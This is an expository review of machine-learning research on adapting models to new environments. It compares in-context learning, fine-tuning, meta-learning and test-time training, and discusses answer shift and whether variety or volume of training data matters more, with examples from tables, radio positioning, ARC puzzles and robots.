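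Careful selection could reduce the number of labels a site needs. *When, Where, How* (2026) compares rules for deciding which row an expert should label next. One rule, EPIC, adds a candidate row to the table with a hypothetical label, then examines the frozen model's new predictions. Repeating this for many candidates takes many passes through the network. With TabPFN, a run took 253 seconds on the smaller datasets and 437 seconds on the larger ones, compared with 13 and 22 seconds for a simpler rule. A few minutes of computing is justified if each label requires a biopsy, but probably not if a clerk can supply one in seconds.

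### Reading a million rows

*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that using a table as context moves computation from training to prediction, where the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of rows. The first TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows and TabPFN-3 can handle a million, which requires about a million times as many comparisons between rows. One pass over a million labelled rows takes about 107 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor.

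Prior Labs avoids most of the repeated work by storing intermediate results. The labelled rows attend only to one another, so the network's calculations for them don't depend on the query. After the first pass, predictions in batches of 100 take 0.1 to 3 milliseconds each. TabPFN-3 processes eight versions of the table by default, and the stored results for a million rows take up about 7 gigabytes per version. Storing results would help Mateformer less, because Mateformer uses different neighbours for different queries.

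For sites that need faster predictions or have no suitable processor, Prior Labs also offers distillation, which trains a small network or a set of decision trees to imitate TabPFN-3 on one dataset. The small model runs on an ordinary processor in less than a millisecond and keeps most of TabPFN-3's accuracy. However, its weights are specific to one site, so the system now needs tuning for each site.

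## The view that a new environment needs new tuning

Supporters of tuning think knowledge of a site belongs in a model's weights. A distilled copy of TabPFN-3 is fast because its weights already hold the information in the site's labelled rows. A frozen model learns nothing from the queries it has answered. Someone can add new labelled cases to its database, but the model can take in only a limited number at once. A hospital that collects confirmed diagnoses for ten years may end up with more scans than that limit allows, whereas a tuned network stays the same size however many scans it has trained on.

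Local training can also be quick. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) tuned two language models separately for each puzzle in a reasoning test, using only the puzzle's own worked examples. On one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, this took 12 seconds per puzzle with one model and 51 with the other. If reading the examples instead adds a twentieth of a second to each query, 51 seconds of tuning saves time overall after about 1,000 queries. A busy radio cell would soon handle that many, so tuning would save time there but not on a puzzle with one question.

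### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples from the new site. Each step moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that reduces the local error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The old sites don't appear in this rule, so nothing stops a step from making the model worse there. Suppose a model has a single weight, which should be 1 at the old site and 3 at the new one, and the error is the squared distance from the right value. With $\alpha=0.25$, three steps move the weight from 1 to 2, 2.5 and 2.75. The error at the new site falls from 4 to 0.06, while the error at the old site rises from 0 to 3.06.

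Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. It occurred in the tuned factory models in 3GPP's simulations. Chen and colleagues also found it when they tuned an ordinary positioning network to move it from a simulated scenario where phones had a clear line of sight to a version with obstructions. Its accuracy improved in the new scenario and fell sharply in the original one.

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep the old weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with little extra storage by freezing each large weight matrix $W$ and training only an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, together they contain about 524,000, or 3% as many. A server can store one such adapter for each site alongside a single copy of the original model. Forgetting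 then matters mainly when one set of weights has to serve several environments, or when the system can't tell which adapter a query needs.

### Training a starting point

Fine-tuning usually starts from weights that did well on earlier data. Meta-learning looks for weights that will do well *after* a little tuning. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MetaLoc*, applied this idea to indoor positioning, using an established method called model-agnostic meta-learning. The training works as follows:

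1. Take several positioning tasks from sites with existing data, and split the recordings for each task into a practice set and a check set.
2. In the inner loop, copy the current weights for each task and tune the copy by one step on the practice set.
3. In the outer loop, measure each tuned copy's error on the check set, and adjust the original weights to reduce the total.
4. Repeat with other tasks. At a new site, start from the final weights and tune them on a few local recordings.

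In symbols, the method minimises

$$\sum_i L_i^{\text{check}}\big(\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{practice}}(\theta)\big).$$

The best starting point for tuning can differ a lot from the best frozen model. For example, a model with one weight $\theta$ might be used at two sites, where its errors are $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta-10)^2$. Pooled training gives $\theta=8$, where the total error is 80 before tuning and 41.6 after one local step with $\alpha=0.1$. Meta-learning gives $\theta=2$, where the total error is 260 before tuning but 12.8 after the same step. The second site's error has a steep slope, so tuning reduces it quickly, and the starting point can be closer to the best value for the site that tunes slowly. MetaLoc uses a common shortcut that ignores second derivatives, which here would give $\theta=5$ and a total error of 20 after tuning.

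In a simple simulation, MetaLoc with 124 local samples was slightly more accurate than a network trained from random weights on 8,000. Gao and colleagues also recorded real Wi-Fi signals at 90 points in a hall and 90 in a cluttered lab, over five days in each. The average errors were:

| Method | Recordings used for tuning | Hall | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaLoc, best version | 15 | 2.07 m | 3.04 m |
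| Ordinary training on earlier data, then tuning | 15 | 2.27 m | 3.97 m |
| Random weights, then tuning | 15 | 2.59 m | 4.19 m |
| Frozen network trained on earlier data | None | 2.89 m | 3.53 m |

In the lab, ordinary tuning did worse than no tuning, which suggests that 15 recordings are too few unless the network's starting weights suit them. The comparison is rough, because the tuned networks chose among five candidate points and the untuned one probably chose among all 90. The 15 recordings also cover only one query, with three at each of its five candidate points. A system that works anywhere on the grid would need 270.

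### Training on the material in the query

Test-time training updates a model after it receives the test data and before it makes its prediction. If the data has no labels, the training signal has to come from the inputs alone. TENT, for instance, trains a model to be more confident, and the model's accuracy on distorted photographs collapsed.

One way to reduce this danger is to let training change very little. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method compares a test image with phrases that each name a style, using a list of adjustable numbers in place of a real word. It picks the closest style and refines its numbers on altered copies of the image. CLIP's own weights stay frozen, but this is still tuning because the refined numbers are learned parameters.

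Labelled examples in a prompt provide a much better signal. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turn a handful of them into a small training set:

1. Remove one example and treat it as a new question, with the remaining examples as context.
2. Do the same for each example, and shuffle the order of the context to create more exercises. For visual puzzles, also rotate and flip the grids or swap their colours.
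3. Train a fresh LoRA adapter on these exercises.
4. Give the tuned model the real question together with all the examples.
5. Return to the original weights before the next task.

With $K$ examples, the exercise that leaves out example $j$ is

$$d_j=\big(\{(x_k,y_k)\}_{k\neq j},\,x_j,\,y_j\big),$$

where the model has to predict $y_j$. The training therefore teaches the model to use this particular task's examples as context.

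### Weights generated by another network

Some sites can supply data but have no hardware for training. In *Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do all the training elsewhere. Their system, DynaDiff, predicts how physical systems such as fluids change over time. An environment is one setting of the physical conditions, such as a particular viscosity. The developers train a base network on all the training environments, then tune it to produce 100 specialised sets of weights for each environment. They then train a generator on these sets of weights. At a new site, the generator receives ten frames of observations and produces a complete predictor with 1 million parameters.

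The generator has to learn which sets of weights are alike, and comparing them number by number is misleading because very different weights can produce the same predictions. Li and colleagues therefore also penalise differences in behaviour,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|f_{\hat w}(x)-f_w(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $w$ is a set of weights from the library, $\hat w$ is the generator's reconstruction of it, and $f$ is the predictor that uses them.

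They tested DynaDiff in new environments of four simulated systems. The typical errors (root mean square) were:

| Predictor | Cylinder flow | Lambda-omega waves | Kolmogorov flow | Navier-Stokes flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, no adaptation | 0.159 | 0.232 | 0.149 | 0.144 |
| DPOT, 500 million parameters | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| Best of four models with 500–600 million | 0.083 | 0.313 | 0.084 | 0.074 |
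| DynaDiff, 1 million parameters | 0.065 | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.064 |
| 1 million parameters, trained in each environment | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.047 |

The generated predictor beat DPOT, a large model trained on all the training environments together, on every system. It also achieved between 72% and 90% of the improvement that a small network gained from local training. But it had two advantages over the large models. Its generator has 380 million parameters, though it could run on a central server, and was given ten frames from the new environment, while all the models predicted from a single starting frame. With two frames instead of ten, DynaDiff's error on the Navier-Stokes system was 0.080, higher than the best large model's 0.074.

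Avoiding local training saved DynaDiff only a few seconds per environment on cylinder flow. It took about 1.6 seconds to generate and run a predictor, while methods that tuned a small network to similar accuracy took 4.4 to 5.5 seconds. But building its library and training its generator took 5,649 seconds, compared with 772 seconds of advance training for CAMEL, the fastest of the other methods to tune. At these rates, DynaDiff would need well over a thousand new environments to recover the extra time. It is more convincing for devices that can't compute gradients.

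Generated weights also depend on how well the library covers the new environment. When the training environments were heavily skewed towards high values of both physical conditions, the error at low values rose from 0.065 to 0.228, though two rival methods exceeded 0.65. In another test, the researchers left one system's equations out of training entirely. Tuning on a single local run then made far more difference than the choice between the DynaDiff and DPOT designs. It increased the number of time steps for which DynaDiff stayed accurate from 15.9 to 46.5, and for DPOT from 14.0 to 41.4.

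### The same examples, read or trained on

A fair comparison of tuning and context has to give both the same local data, and many published tests don't. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work on language models for this. Some studies fine-tuned for only one pass through the data and others for two to five, and the data for one kind of tuning never went into the frozen model's context.

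Akyürek and colleagues ran one of the cleaner comparisons on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language tasks that includes matching brackets and putting adjectives in order. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters received ten examples of each task:

| Use of the ten examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not used | 40.9% |
| Read as context by the frozen model | 50.5% |
| Training on each example separately | 51.5% |
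| Test-time training, with the examples also in context | 57.8% |

Reading the examples was almost as good as ordinary fine-tuning on them and provided more than half of the total improvement, though doing both worked best. On two of the 27 tasks, test-time training lowered accuracy by at least two percentage points. The largest drop was in evaluating logical expressions, from 85.7% to 80.4%, so tuning can lower accuracy even on the task it is meant for. Training one adapter on all the tasks together improved the average on these tasks, but on visual puzzles a shared adapter solved about a quarter fewer than separate ones, probably because the puzzles look alike but follow conflicting rules.

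The gain from training doesn't seem to require changing the model's original weights. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) trains the network's internal representation of the examples. The method did about as well as test-time training on three collections of language tasks, including BIG-Bench Hard, and solved the same number of visual puzzles. It is still a form of tuning, but it produces a better version of the context for each site.

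A comparison between two methods can be unfair even when both get the same number of examples, if one also draws on extra knowledge. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), advanced language models were given 16 examples of a task and edited the weights of a much smaller model. They matched fine-tuning when they could add examples from their own knowledge. When GPT-6 Astra could use only the original 16, its edits scored five to seven points below fine-tuning. When fine-tuning also received the added examples, it caught up with the unrestricted edits.

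### Abstract puzzles

The best-known success of test-time training is on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, each one is in effect a new environment. Akyürek and colleagues' system solved 18.3% of 400 puzzles by reading the examples and 47.1% with test-time training. Some of this gain came from voting over rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle, which doesn't require tuning.

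More training on each new puzzle raises scores further but takes longer. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) increased the amount of training per puzzle about 20-fold for two small networks. Scores rose in every comparison, with median gains of 6.1 and 5.4 percentage points. The larger network's time per puzzle rose from two or three minutes to about half an hour on an A100, a data-centre processor. That network could solve 35.5% of the puzzles with no earlier training, compared with 40.0% at best after training on other puzzles. The smaller network depended much more on earlier training, and its best score was 37.5% with it and 19.6% without it.

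ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on these puzzles, partly credits adaptation at test time for the top scores in 2024 and 2025. But large frozen models have done better outside the contest. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8% on the original puzzles, well above all their tuned systems. The third-placed contest entry on a harder version relied on test-time training and scored 12.6%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-5.2 reached 75% on that version with changes to the prompt and the surrounding code but no special training, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

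These scores don't settle which approach is better. The 75% came from a different set of puzzles, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* points out that contest entries run under strict computing limits. Nobody in these comparisons tuned the large models on each puzzle, which might have improved their scores too. Still, a stronger frozen model can evidently do without local training on tasks where a weaker one needs it.

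### Radio cells, tables and robots

In positioning, the frozen analogical model did better than models tuned to the new environment. When Chen and colleagues moved networks to the scenario with obstructions, an ordinary network was still much less accurate than the analogical model after several tuning passes over the full training data. In a separate test on five neighbouring cells, a network first trained on several cells was still less accurate after 50 passes of tuning in the new one. The frozen analogical model, trained on four of the cells, was also more accurate in the fifth than models trained only there.

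This comparison favours context partly because the two networks have different designs and the analogical model normally receives a rough position that the ordinary network lacks. In a single scenario, however, a version without that position had comparable accuracy. It began with random references and used its first estimate to find closer ones. The more informative result is that tuning the analogical model improved it further, with no obvious forgetting. Reference examples therefore replaced the tuning of an ordinary network, but didn't provide all the benefit of local data.

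TabPFN-3's results on tables have a similar limitation. They show that reading labelled rows can replace training a conventional model, but they don't show how much TabPFN-3 itself would gain from tuning on the same rows.

The number of examples can be a poor measure of how much local data a robot learning method uses. In *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) tuned a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Ordinary fine-tuning on one demonstration of a simulated task gave it a success rate of about 4%. They then trained it further through practice. The robot attempts the task several times from the same starting position, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a score of 1 and the others get −1/3. If all four fail, the method discards them, so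 the robot must sometimes succeed before it can improve.

After 15 rounds of practice, the success rate was 97%. The experiment compares two kinds of tuning, so it doesn't show whether a frozen model could have used the demonstration as context. The tuned model also had much more local experience than the single demonstration, because every round involved many attempts and a reliable signal of which ones succeeded. In a simulator, failed attempts use only computing time, but a real robot might break things, and someone would have to reset the scene after each try.

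## Whether the same input calls for different answers in different environments

The four views part first over answer shift. Suppose an input has answer A in half of all environments and answer B in the other half, and is equally common in both. A frozen model that sees only this input has to treat it the same way everywhere. If it answers A with probability $p$, its average accuracy on this input is

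$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12.$$

The $p$ cancels out, so neither more training data nor a larger model can raise the average above 50%. A model that always answers A reaches 50% by being right in half of the environments and wrong in the rest, and a model that guesses at random reaches it within each environment.

Zhu and colleagues give the general form of this limit. The best possible accuracy for a model that sees only the input is

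$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\max_k P(Y=k\mid X)\big],$$

where $P$ averages over all environments. If the answers to an input split 70 to 30, the limit on that input is 70%. If evenly split inputs make up a tenth of all queries and the rest have clear answers, the overall limit is 95%.

They also prove that information about the environment raises the best possible accuracy by at least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest lead in probability that the best answer has over its nearest rival once a model has this information, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that two environments, drawn at random for the same input, call for different predictions. For the date 03/04/2026, if day-first and month-first order are equally common, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is one half. The guaranteed gain is then 25 percentage points, and the actual gain is 50.

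Where ambiguous inputs are common, no approach that relies on the query alone can overcome this limit. Searching for stable relationships fails because nothing in the date has a stable relation to the right order. Training on pooled data from more environments only gives a more precise estimate of the 50%, and the guarantee by Dwork and colleagues doesn't apply because no candidate is good in every environment. A model could return both answers, as in the work of Tsibulsky and colleagues, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

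Context and tuning both avoid the limit because they let the prediction for the same query differ between sites. They can help only if the material from the site contains information about the answer.

### Three conditions for useful context

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues state when unlabelled context can contain such information. They use conditional mutual information, $I(A;B\mid C)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$ for someone who already knows $C$. One bit is the information in the answer to an even yes-or-no question. With $X$ for the query, $Y$ for its answer, $E$ for the environment and $S$ for a set of other inputs from that environment, the conditions are:

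- The context adds information about the answer: $I(S;Y\mid X)>0$.
- The context adds information about the environment: $I(S;E\mid X)>0$.
- The environment matters to the answer once the query is known: $I(Y;E\mid X)>0$.

Adding information about the answer is the goal, and the other two conditions are necessary for it. The context is related to the answer only through the environment, so

$$I(S;Y\mid X)\ \le\ \min\{\,I(S;E\mid X),\ I(Y;E\mid X)\,\}.$$

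The date 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March, and knowing the country resolves that one bit of uncertainty. Five other dates from the same file reveal whether the day or the month comes first about 99% of the time, so they supply about 0.99 bits. They add nothing if the query is 25/12/2025, because 25 can only be the day. Context is also useless under pure input shift, where some inputs become more or less common but each keeps the same answer. A batch of tree photographs may show whether the user is in Norway or Portugal, but the correct label for a photograph of a birch is the same in both countries, so $I(Y;E\mid X)$ is zero.

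Two conditions are necessary for context to improve predictions: it must carry information about the environment, and the environment must affect the answer. Meeting both isn't always enough. Suppose a third clinic joins the two whose scans look alike but whose cut-offs for suspicious nodules are 5 mm and 10 mm. The third sees only nodules above 10 mm and reports them all. Other scans help to identify the third clinic, but this doesn't improve the prediction for a 15 mm nodule, because all three clinics report it. A 7 mm nodule must come from one of the first two clinics, which give different answers, but other scans can't distinguish them. The context therefore never improves a prediction, although both conditions hold. Müller and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the context identifies the environment completely.

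These results describe ideal predictors. Information about the environment can improve a limited model's predictions even under pure input shift. For example, one instrument might give readings from 0 to 2 with a cut-off at 1, and another readings from 4 to 6 with a cut-off at 5. A flexible rule can classify both sets from the reading alone, but a rule with a single cut-off also needs the instrument's identity as an input.

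Zhu and colleagues found roughly this pattern on the PACS pictures when they gave a classifier a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". The description raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with features from a small version of DINOv2, an image network, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with the large version. With the newer DINOv3, however, a medium-sized version gained more than the small one.

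### A trend that reverses

Müller and colleagues' main example is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They simulated five environments, but three firms with round numbers are enough to show the effect. The firms have equally many employees, and experience within each firm varies with a standard deviation of one year:

| | Average experience | Average pay | Pay with three years' experience |
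|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 2 years | £80,000 | £90,000 |
| Firm B | 4 years | £60,000 | £50,000 |
| Firm C | 6 years | £40,000 | £10,000 |

Within each firm, an extra year of experience adds £10,000 to pay. A straight line fitted to the pooled data instead predicts about £4,500 less for each extra year, because the firms with more experienced staff pay less.

People with three years' experience are equally common in firms A and B and very rare in firm C. A model that sees only experience does best by predicting about £70,000, which is £20,000 wrong in both A and B. If the model also sees the experience of other employees at the firm, it can calculate their average, $m$, and predict

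$$\text{pay in thousands}=100+10x-20m,$$

where $x$ is the person's own experience. This is exactly right in all three firms. With a sample of 32 colleagues, the average is typically off by 0.18 years, which makes the prediction wrong by about £3,500.

The formula also works for a new firm with average experience of five years and average pay of £50,000. It fails for a firm with average experience of six years and average pay of £80,000, because that firm breaks the pattern that linked experience to pay across the training firms. The three conditions show that context is informative in the environments considered, but the same context may mean something different in a new environment.

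### Testing the conditions with five models

A developer can check the conditions before relying on context. Müller and colleagues do this by training five models on the same data:

| What the model predicts | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The answer | The query |
| The answer | The query and context |
| The answer | The query and the environment's label |
| The environment | The query |
| The environment | The query and context |

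They then compare models that predict the same thing, and divide the improvement by the score of the model that received only the query. If the environment's label doesn't improve predictions of the answer, context shouldn't either. They ran the full test on four collections:

| Collection | Environment identified from one input | From several inputs | Did the label help? | Did context help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
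| Simulated Simpson's paradox | 86–91% | 100% (32 inputs) | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated images of objects | 44–50% | 98–99.6% (128 inputs) | Yes | Yes |
| PACS | 99.7% | 100% (4 inputs) | No | No |
| Office-Home | 86.2% | 98.5% (4 inputs) | No | No |

In the simulated images, the task was to predict an object's true size, which was its apparent size plus a constant that depended on the environment. Microscopes with different calibrations would create a similar problem. The background colour differed slightly between environments, so one image was a poor guide to the right constant, but 128 images were a very good one. PACS meets neither necessary condition, since one picture is enough to tell a sketch from a photograph, and the style doesn't change what the object is. In Office-Home, extra pictures helped to identify the environment, but knowing the environment didn't help to name the object.

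The results agree with the theory, but both successes came from data that the researchers designed to meet its conditions. The handwriting test of in-context risk minimisation is better evidence that unlabelled context can help with real inputs. The five-model test can also mislead if its models are weak. A weak context model may miss useful information, and a weak baseline may make context look useful when a better baseline would not need it.

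Good results in familiar environments also don't guarantee success in a new one. Müller and colleagues trained models to predict bicycle rentals from the weather, treating each season as an environment. Context slightly reduced the error in familiar seasons, but when they held out winter, the context model's mean squared error rose from 2.1 to 5.7.

### How common answer shift is

The best evidence on how often answers change comes from tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied five datasets on income, health insurance, house moves, taxi trips and road accidents. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and measured how much of each loss of accuracy was due to input shift and how much to answer shift.

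*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a model's error in two places on the inputs they share, giving most weight to inputs that are common in both and none to inputs that occur in only one. The inputs are then the same for both places, so any difference in error comes from the answers. Suppose a model's error is 20% in California and 30% in Puerto Rico. If its error on the shared inputs is 21% with Californian answers and 29% with Puerto Rican ones, the difference in answers accounts for eight of the ten percentage points.

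Accuracy fell by more than eight points in 169 pairs of training and test settings. Answer shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of them, though the paper's introduction puts the share of falls due mainly to answer shift at 80%. Some examples are:

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to answer shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
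| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California | South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Road accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The researchers counted only pairs with a large fall, so these figures don't show that answers change in 87% of all new environments. Three of the five datasets also come from the US census, so the pairs are far from independent. In older benchmarks that compare groups by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group.

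Answer shift also makes it harder to choose a model, because accuracy on the training population becomes a much less reliable guide to accuracy on the new one. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods with 200 settings each. When they created a pure input shift by changing the mix of ages, accuracy on the training population explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new population. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, which involves answer shift, it explained only 19%.

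Many of these shifts may come from missing information. Adding a variable about English to the income data reduced the drop in performance between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. Answer shift depends on what the input includes, so a developer can sometimes remove it by measuring another variable. This can make stable relationships easier to find, but someone has to identify the missing variable and collect it.

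Changes in how common each answer is can have the same effect. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) links such changes to losses of accuracy. Suppose half of the people with a disease have a certain symptom, compared with 5% of everyone else. If 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 9% chance of having it. If 20% of patients have the disease, the chance is 71%, so the most likely answer changes from healthy to ill. Unlabelled records can help reveal this change, because the share of patients with the symptom rises from about 5% to 14%.

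In language tasks, people often disagree about the right answer. Zhu and colleagues used a dataset in which 1,481 people had rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, and treated each person as an environment. About 40% of the labels conflicted. Of the five people who rated one sentence about old people's appearance, two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A model given only that sentence can match at most two of the five.

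Giving a language model each rater's age, region, politics and other details raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. This suggests that the right answer to the same input depends very strongly on the rater, but it may not show that the model can generalise to new people. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the test raters also appeared in the training data, and such a detailed profile could almost identify an individual rater.

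Liu and colleagues expect the correct answer for a given input to vary less between environments when the input is an image or text, because pixels and words usually contain most of what a person needs to label them. The results on image benchmarks fit this expectation better than those on the sentiment ratings or radio positioning.

### What "domain generalisation" assumes

Chen and colleagues claim that domain generalisation assumes the mapping from input to answer does not change between environments. This claim fits much of the field's practice, especially on image benchmarks.

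The definitions don't require the mapping from inputs to right answers to stay fixed across environments. Like Blanchard and colleagues, *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) includes changes in the right answers (concept shift) as well as in the inputs (covariate shift). Even the survey that Chen and colleagues cite for the term "domain generalization" defines the goal as a function with the lowest error in an unseen domain. That sentence, which Zhu and colleagues quote, limits the model's input to the query but allows the mapping to change.

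The dispute is partly about what counts as the input. Chen and colleagues rewrite the changing function $g_S(H)$ as a single function $g^*(S^*,H)$, where $S^*$ stands for whatever is specific to the scenario. Blanchard and colleagues similarly treat the query and the distribution of inputs around it as one extended input. The rule for reading a date changes between London and New York if the input is the date alone, but not if the input also includes the country.

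The two problems still differ in whether labelled data are available from the new environment. Blanchard and colleagues assume that none are, and they class methods that use a few such labels as transfer learning. Analogical learning needs labelled reference points from every new site. Chen and colleagues are therefore right to place their problem outside domain generalisation, but the need for labels is a better reason than the changing mapping.

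## Whether variety of environments matters more than volume of data

Even where one model could be right in every environment, a developer has to choose between data from many environments and more data from a few. Theoretical bounds can't show which is better for a particular network, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The most informative experiments vary the number of environments and keep the total amount of data fixed. If instead one robot is trained on 100 demonstrations from each of ten kitchens and another on 100 from a single kitchen, the first has both more varied data and ten times as much of it, and either difference could explain a better result.

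### Game levels and chaotic systems

An early experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level from a random number, so the supply is practically unlimited. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained nine agents by rewarding them for reaching the coin. Eight trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every game. The researchers then stopped training the agents and tested them on new levels.

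Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so agents with more levels saw more variety in the same amount of training. The ninth agent met about two million levels. If the others also played about two million games, the agent with 100 levels played each level about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each level about 125 times.

Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent trained on unlimited levels did best on new ones. Earlier research on transfer between games had used far fewer levels. The number of levels needed also depends on the network and the training method. A deeper image network did better on new levels with every training set, and covering random patches of the image with coloured rectangles also helped agents trained on 500 levels.

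In a harder version of the game, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on the levels they had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a large set includes easier levels, where an agent can learn skills that help it in the harder ones.

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) studied variety in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state soon lead to very different outcomes. Here each environment is a set of equations. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find 20,000 chaotic systems and trained a forecasting network on simulated data from them. When they increased the number of distinct systems but kept the amount of data fixed, forecasts for unseen systems improved in a regular way, known as a scaling law. Without retraining, the network could also forecast some measurements from real experiments.

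That success was mainly short-term. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a model of a food chain. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, but its long forecasts could drift towards a constant value, and it couldn't reliably detect when the system would collapse.

### Robots in new rooms

Robot researchers can't generate real rooms with a program, so it matters how many they need. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) had people demonstrate tasks with a hand-held gripper, then trained networks to imitate the demonstrations. The main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. For each task, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, using the same object throughout. About 105 of the 120 were usable.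 They trained separate networks on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, using either all the usable demonstrations from each environment or only a fraction. Each network then controlled a robot in eight new environments, where a tester scored each step of the task.

This design allows comparisons between datasets of equal volume. For example, eight environments with all their demonstrations provide about as much data as 32 environments with a quarter of theirs. Scores in new environments rose with the number of training environments even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. More demonstrations per environment helped at first, but increasing the number from about 50 to about 100 made almost no difference.

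The shortfall from a perfect score followed roughly a power law in the number of environments, so each doubling of that number reduced the shortfall by about the same proportion. If every doubling removed a quarter of the shortfall, the five doublings from 1 environment to 32 would leave 24% of it. Improvement does not stop at any particular number, but each new environment adds less than the one before.

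Networks generalized to new objects more easily than to new rooms. When Lin, Hu and colleagues varied the objects and kept the room the same, networks trained on eight objects scored above 0.8 out of 1 on new objects, and those trained on 32 scored above 0.9. Networks trained on more objects also needed fewer demonstrations of each.

Based on these results, the researchers settled on collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment. Four people collected the data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new environments with new objects. This is impressive for 1,600 demonstrations per task, although eight environments are too few to reveal rare failures.

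Xue, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Camera Choice*, also kept the total amount of data fixed when they trained a robot to pick up a cup in front of different backgrounds. With a very wide-angle (fisheye) camera on its wrist, the robot succeeded more than 95% of the time in unseen scenes after training in eight. Extra scenes helped less with an ordinary camera. The fisheye camera captures more of the background, which makes it easy for a network to become dependent on one scene but also increases the benefit of training in several. The improvement was smaller in simulation, even with 32 scenes, which they attribute to plainer backgrounds and to an image network that had not already been trained on other pictures.

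Volume can still matter when demonstrations are scarce. In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar power law for the mouse task with 64 pairs of environment and object. They also tuned a block-sorting robot on demonstrations that corrected its mistakes. Adding 12 corrections from one scene raised its score in three other scenes from 0.66 to 0.76, and adding 48 from that scene raised it to 0.87. When the 48 corrections came equally from all four scenes, the score in the other three was 0.93, though those scenes were no longer new to the robot. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without corrections from those three scenes.

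### From rooms to homes

A robot in a new home faces a different layout, different furniture and different objects all at once. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025), a paper on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, examines how performance in new homes depends on the number of distinct training environments. All its tests took place in environments that were not in the training data. Mock homes allowed controlled comparisons, and three real homes provided the most realistic test.

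*RDT2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model that used more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations from over 100 homes. It reports steady improvement as the amount of data and the size of the network increased together. That is useful for planning a larger system, but it doesn't separate the effect of more homes from the effects of more hours and a larger network.

### Simulated houses

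*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, has the main result that suggests volume matters more than variety. Its networks learned entirely from demonstrations in simulated houses and then controlled real robots without tuning. In one experiment on picking up an object, using more houses while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000 made little difference, either in simulation or with a real robot. Performance did improve as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 25,000 and then 50,000, all from the same 5,000 houses.

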